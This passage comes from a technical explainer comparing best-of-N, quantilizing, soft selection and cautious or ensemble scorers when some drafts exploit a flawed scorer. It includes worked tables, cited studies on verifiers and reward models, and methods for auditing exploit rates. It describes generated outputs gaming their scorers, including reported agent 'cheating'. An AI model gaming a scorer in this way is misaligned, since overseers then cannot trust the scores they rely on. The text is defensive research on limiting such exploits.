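The gain from 0.80 to 0.85 is useful but modest. Most of the damage in the table comes from a badly chosen N. If a developer raises N from 9 to 100 because computation has become cheaper, the average falls to −0.06, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.15 can use 100 or 1,000 drafts without harm. But a quantilizer doesn't protect against a badly chosen q, and with q = 0.01 it averages −0.10.

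### Where the ranking flips

The order of the rules depends on how common exploits are and how much harm they do. In this table, the "cautious" scorer is the lower-bound score that catches 70% of exploits:

| Rule | As above | No exploits | 1 exploit in 100 | Exploits worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.80 | 0.91 | −0.13 | 0.90 |
| Best-of-100 | −0.06 | 0.99 | −5.98 | 0.90 |
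| First score above 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.94 |
| Top tenth | 0.84 | 0.95 | −0.14 | 0.94 |
| Best-of-100, cautious scorer | 0.67 | 0.99 | −1.86 | 0.96 |
| Top tenth, cautious scorer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

With no exploits, best-of-N beats the top tenth when N exceeds 19. But a large N is the better choice only if exploits are very rare. If they are worth −10, best-of-100 beats the top tenth only when fewer than about one draft in 25,000 is an exploit.

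Once more than about one draft in 220 is an exploit, a random draft is worth more on average than a pick from the top tenth. The best q rises as exploits become more common. When one draft in 100 is an exploit, the best q is 0.47, which gives an average value of 0.54. When one in 21 is, the best q reaches 1, which means no selection at all. The average draft is then worth exactly 0, the same as submitting nothing.

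If exploits are worthless but not harmful, the cautious scorer does slightly better with best-of-100 than with the top tenth, because it misses too few exploits to justify accepting lower-scoring candidates. The top tenth does better when the harm from an exploit exceeds about 0.5.

A cautious scorer may also reject good drafts for being unusual. Suppose it moves the best 5% of ordinary drafts to the bottom along with the exploits it catches. The top tenth then averages 0.87 instead of 0.92, which is still better than 0.84 without the cautious scorer. If fewer than about one draft in 1,500 were an exploit, rejecting the good drafts would lose more value than catching the exploits saved. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, this scorer passes only half as many ordinary drafts, so the share of exploits among passing drafts doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

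### Combining rules

The best row in the first table combines two rules that reduce different parts of the risk. The cautious scorer reduces the share of exploits near the top, and quantilizing limits how much selection can amplify those that remain. If the scorer misses a share m of exploits, the exploit rate is

m · ε/q,

or 0.3 × 0.001/0.1 = 0.3% here. The product also shows what happens if one part fails. If a new kind of exploit gets past the cautious scorer every time, m rises to 1 and the exploit rate returns to 1%, while best-of-100 with the same scorer would go back to 9.5%.

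*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* takes a weighted sum of several models' scores, including the log-probability that the proposer gives its own draft, and then applies soft best-of-N. It fits the weights on a small set of prompts whose candidates have known true values. The weights may be negative, so a scorer that usually ranks the worse candidate higher can still be useful. Like HedgeTune, the method can only correct errors that appear in the labelled set.

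Khattar and colleagues applied this to their simulated robot arm by refitting the weights on safety and progress for each type of verifier error. In one group of tasks, the robot had to avoid harming a simulated person. Soft selection from 75 candidates completed 34 of 50 of these episodes safely with the original weights and 43 of 50 with the refitted ones. Across 57 test cases with the same verifier error, however, the safe completion rate rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. With another type of error, refitting made both safety and completion worse.

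### Studies that test several rules on one scorer

In the constructed example the exploits are simple and the errors are known. Real comparisons are scarcer and less clear. Khattar and colleagues tested ordinary and soft best-of-N on the same flawed verifiers, with 75 candidates each time. This table uses the soft settings that they single out as having done well:

| Verifier error | Safe completion, best-of-75 → soft | Episodes with a violation, best-of-75 → soft |
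|---|---|---|
| Arm simulated as too sluggish | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm simulated as too responsive | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

The margin of error on safe completion is about three points, and choosing the settings after the fact makes soft selection look better than it should. Surprisingly, the 53.0% is higher than the 49.8% that best-of-75 achieved with a perfect verifier. That verifier is perfect only over the next five control steps, so always choosing its highest-scoring candidate may cause problems for the arm later.

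Gui and colleagues compared soft best-of-N with lowering N. They chose the limit on N using half the labelled prompts and tested it on the other half. In the six pairings where the highest-scoring answers were worse than average, both methods raised accuracy by about nine percentage points over best-of-32. Across all 65 pairings, the gains were 0.9 points for the lower N and 0.7 for soft selection, too close to tell apart. In three of the six, adding even one extra draft lowered accuracy. The scorer in one of these pairings was Nemotron-340B, a very large reward model, so size alone doesn't prevent this failure.

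Hsu and colleagues found that both best-of-N and soft best-of-N eventually lost accuracy as N grew, while the linear rule stopped improving early. They found the same pattern on open-ended instructions, where they used a reward model's score as a proxy for true value. Afrin and Shihab tested ways to combine five scorers and found little difference in correct answers, but relying on the best single scorer produced more inflated scores than using the mean.

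None of these studies tested picking at random from the top fraction of candidates. They also differ in their tasks, scorers and measures, so their results can't be combined into one ranking. When a study compared two alternatives to plain best-of-N on the same candidates, the difference between them was usually small. Whether the developer had noticed that the scorer was failing mattered more than which alternative they used.

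### What the rules cost to run

| Rule | Drafts | Scoring | Settings to calibrate | Drawback in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | One score each | N | Raising N can do harm |
| First to pass | Varies | One score each, stops early | Threshold | May submit nothing |
| Top fraction q | Several times 1/q | One score each | q | Random output |
| Linear weights | One pool for the cutoff, then more | One score each | β | Random output |
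| Lower-bound score | N | About one extra check each | Weight of the penalty | Rejects unusual successes |
| Ensemble | N | One score per scorer | Common scale | Shared errors get through |

First-to-pass gets the benefit of a cap with the fewest drafts. In the constructed example, a threshold of 0.9 takes ten drafts on average and gives a value of 0.84. A random pick from the top tenth reaches only 0.80 with ten drafts, because the top tenth is then a single draft and the rule is the same as best-of-10. It needs 20 drafts to reach 0.82 and about 100 to reach 0.84.

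The number of drafts is unpredictable, though. About 4% of tasks need more than 30, and a system limited to ten would submit nothing 35% of the time. If it has to submit something, it can take the first draft that passes and fall back on the highest-scoring of the ten if none does. This averages 0.83 with 6.5 drafts, a better result than best-of-10 from fewer drafts. The fallback never picks an exploit here, because an exploit would have passed, but on hard tasks it would often submit poor work.

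Huang and colleagues show that the linear rule needs roughly 1/ε drafts to reach its best guarantee, where ε is now the scorer's typical error. Best-of-N needs roughly ε^(−2/3) drafts to reach its own best guarantee, which is weaker. With an error of 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is 100 drafts for the linear rule and 22 for best-of-N. If the linear rule rejects every draft in its second stage, it draws one more and returns it without any selection.

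According to Yu and colleagues, the extra check for the lower-bound score takes about as much computation as scoring the draft once more and can run at the same time. The lower-bound score needs labels only for setting the penalty weight well. The computation for the similarity bonus grows much faster as drafts are added, from 4,950 comparisons for 100 drafts to 499,500 for 1,000.

Random output makes it harder to reproduce a bug or explain a decision. Fixing the random seed for each request before drafting begins solves this without weakening the cap. Randomness is a bigger problem if users can resubmit a request until they like the answer, because they are then running their own best-of-N on top of the system's rule.

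### Auditing a selector as N rises

A developer can measure most of this on their own system. The usual method is to generate a pool of K drafts for each of many tasks, score them all, and have a person or a better test establish their true values. Suppose the drafts for one task are sorted from lowest score to highest, and r₍ⱼ₎ is the true value of the j-th. If N drafts are drawn at random from the pool, the average true value of the highest-scoring one is

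the sum over j from N to K of r₍ⱼ₎ · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that draft j is the highest-ranked of the N. Gui and colleagues use this formula to get the whole curve from a single labelled pool. For example, if four drafts have true values 0, 1, 1 and 0 in order of score, best-of-N averages 0.5 for N = 1 and N = 2, 0.25 for N = 3, and 0 for N = 4. A developer can replay the other rules on the same labels.

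The curve covers N only up to the number of candidates in the pool. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top share δ of scores can change best-of-N's average by at most the range of true values times 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. In the constructed example, this bound is 0.11 for N = 10 and about 7 for N = 1,000. A curve that rises up to N = 32 is therefore no evidence that N = 1,000 is safe.

The average can also hide failures on particular tasks. In Khattar and colleagues' tests, safe completion rose slightly across all cases as N grew. But with noise in the verifier's object positions, safe completion of a task that involved handing over a soda fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. They picked such tasks because the effect was strong there, and ran each only ten times per setting. Their count of unsafe choices that the verifier had predicted to be safe is firmer evidence. With noisy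 positions and a filter that rejected predicted violations, that count rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

A scorer's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for such an audit. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but much of that came from differences between prompts in how good their responses generally were. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and selecting by score captured only 21% of the gain a perfect selector would have made over a random pick.

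Two-thirds of the pairs of responses were tied. Breaking ties at random makes a selector behave a little like a quantilizer, except that nobody chose the size of the top group. In a separate test, Landesberg asked the judge to compare two responses directly, and the share of the possible gain captured rose from 21% to 61%, though some very easy pairs inflated the result. Landesberg recommends reporting this share along with the correlation within prompts, the tie rate and how often the selector picks the best response. In the constructed example, the top tenth captures about 70% of the possible gain, while best-of-100 captures −109%.

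The audit's reliability depends on the measure that stands in for true value. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families in that role. The correlation between them was 0.42 on school-maths questions and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of model could decide which selector looked better. Afrin and Shihab also tried to derive a formal limit on the loss from an audit. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be informative in any of 855 settings, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

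Bhandari and colleagues audited for blatant cheating and found nine cases when there were four candidate actions per turn and four cases when there were eight. There is no sign in these counts that cheating increases with more candidates, but they are too small to rule out a modest increase.

Rare exploits are hard to find by checking drafts at random. In the constructed example, a developer would have to check about 3,000 random drafts for a 95% chance of finding one exploit. Checking the winners of best-of-100 would take only 30, because selection makes exploits more common among the winners. The safer rules are harder to audit directly, requiring about 300 checks for the top tenth and 1,000 for the top tenth with a cautious scorer.

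This suggests using best-of-N as a test even in a system that will never use it in deployment. Suppose the developer runs best-of-100 in a sandbox, checks 30 winners and finds three exploits. If exploits outrank everything else, a 10% rate among winners means a base rate of about 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or one draft in 1,000, and the formula for the best q gives 0.15. This estimate is rough, because with three exploits in 30 the true rate among winners could be from 2% to 27%, which puts the best q between 0.07 and 0.26. If the base rate really is one in 1,000, quantilizing at q = 0.07 still averages 0.81 and at q = 0.26 averages 0.83, compared with 0.85 at the best q and −0.06 for best-of-100.
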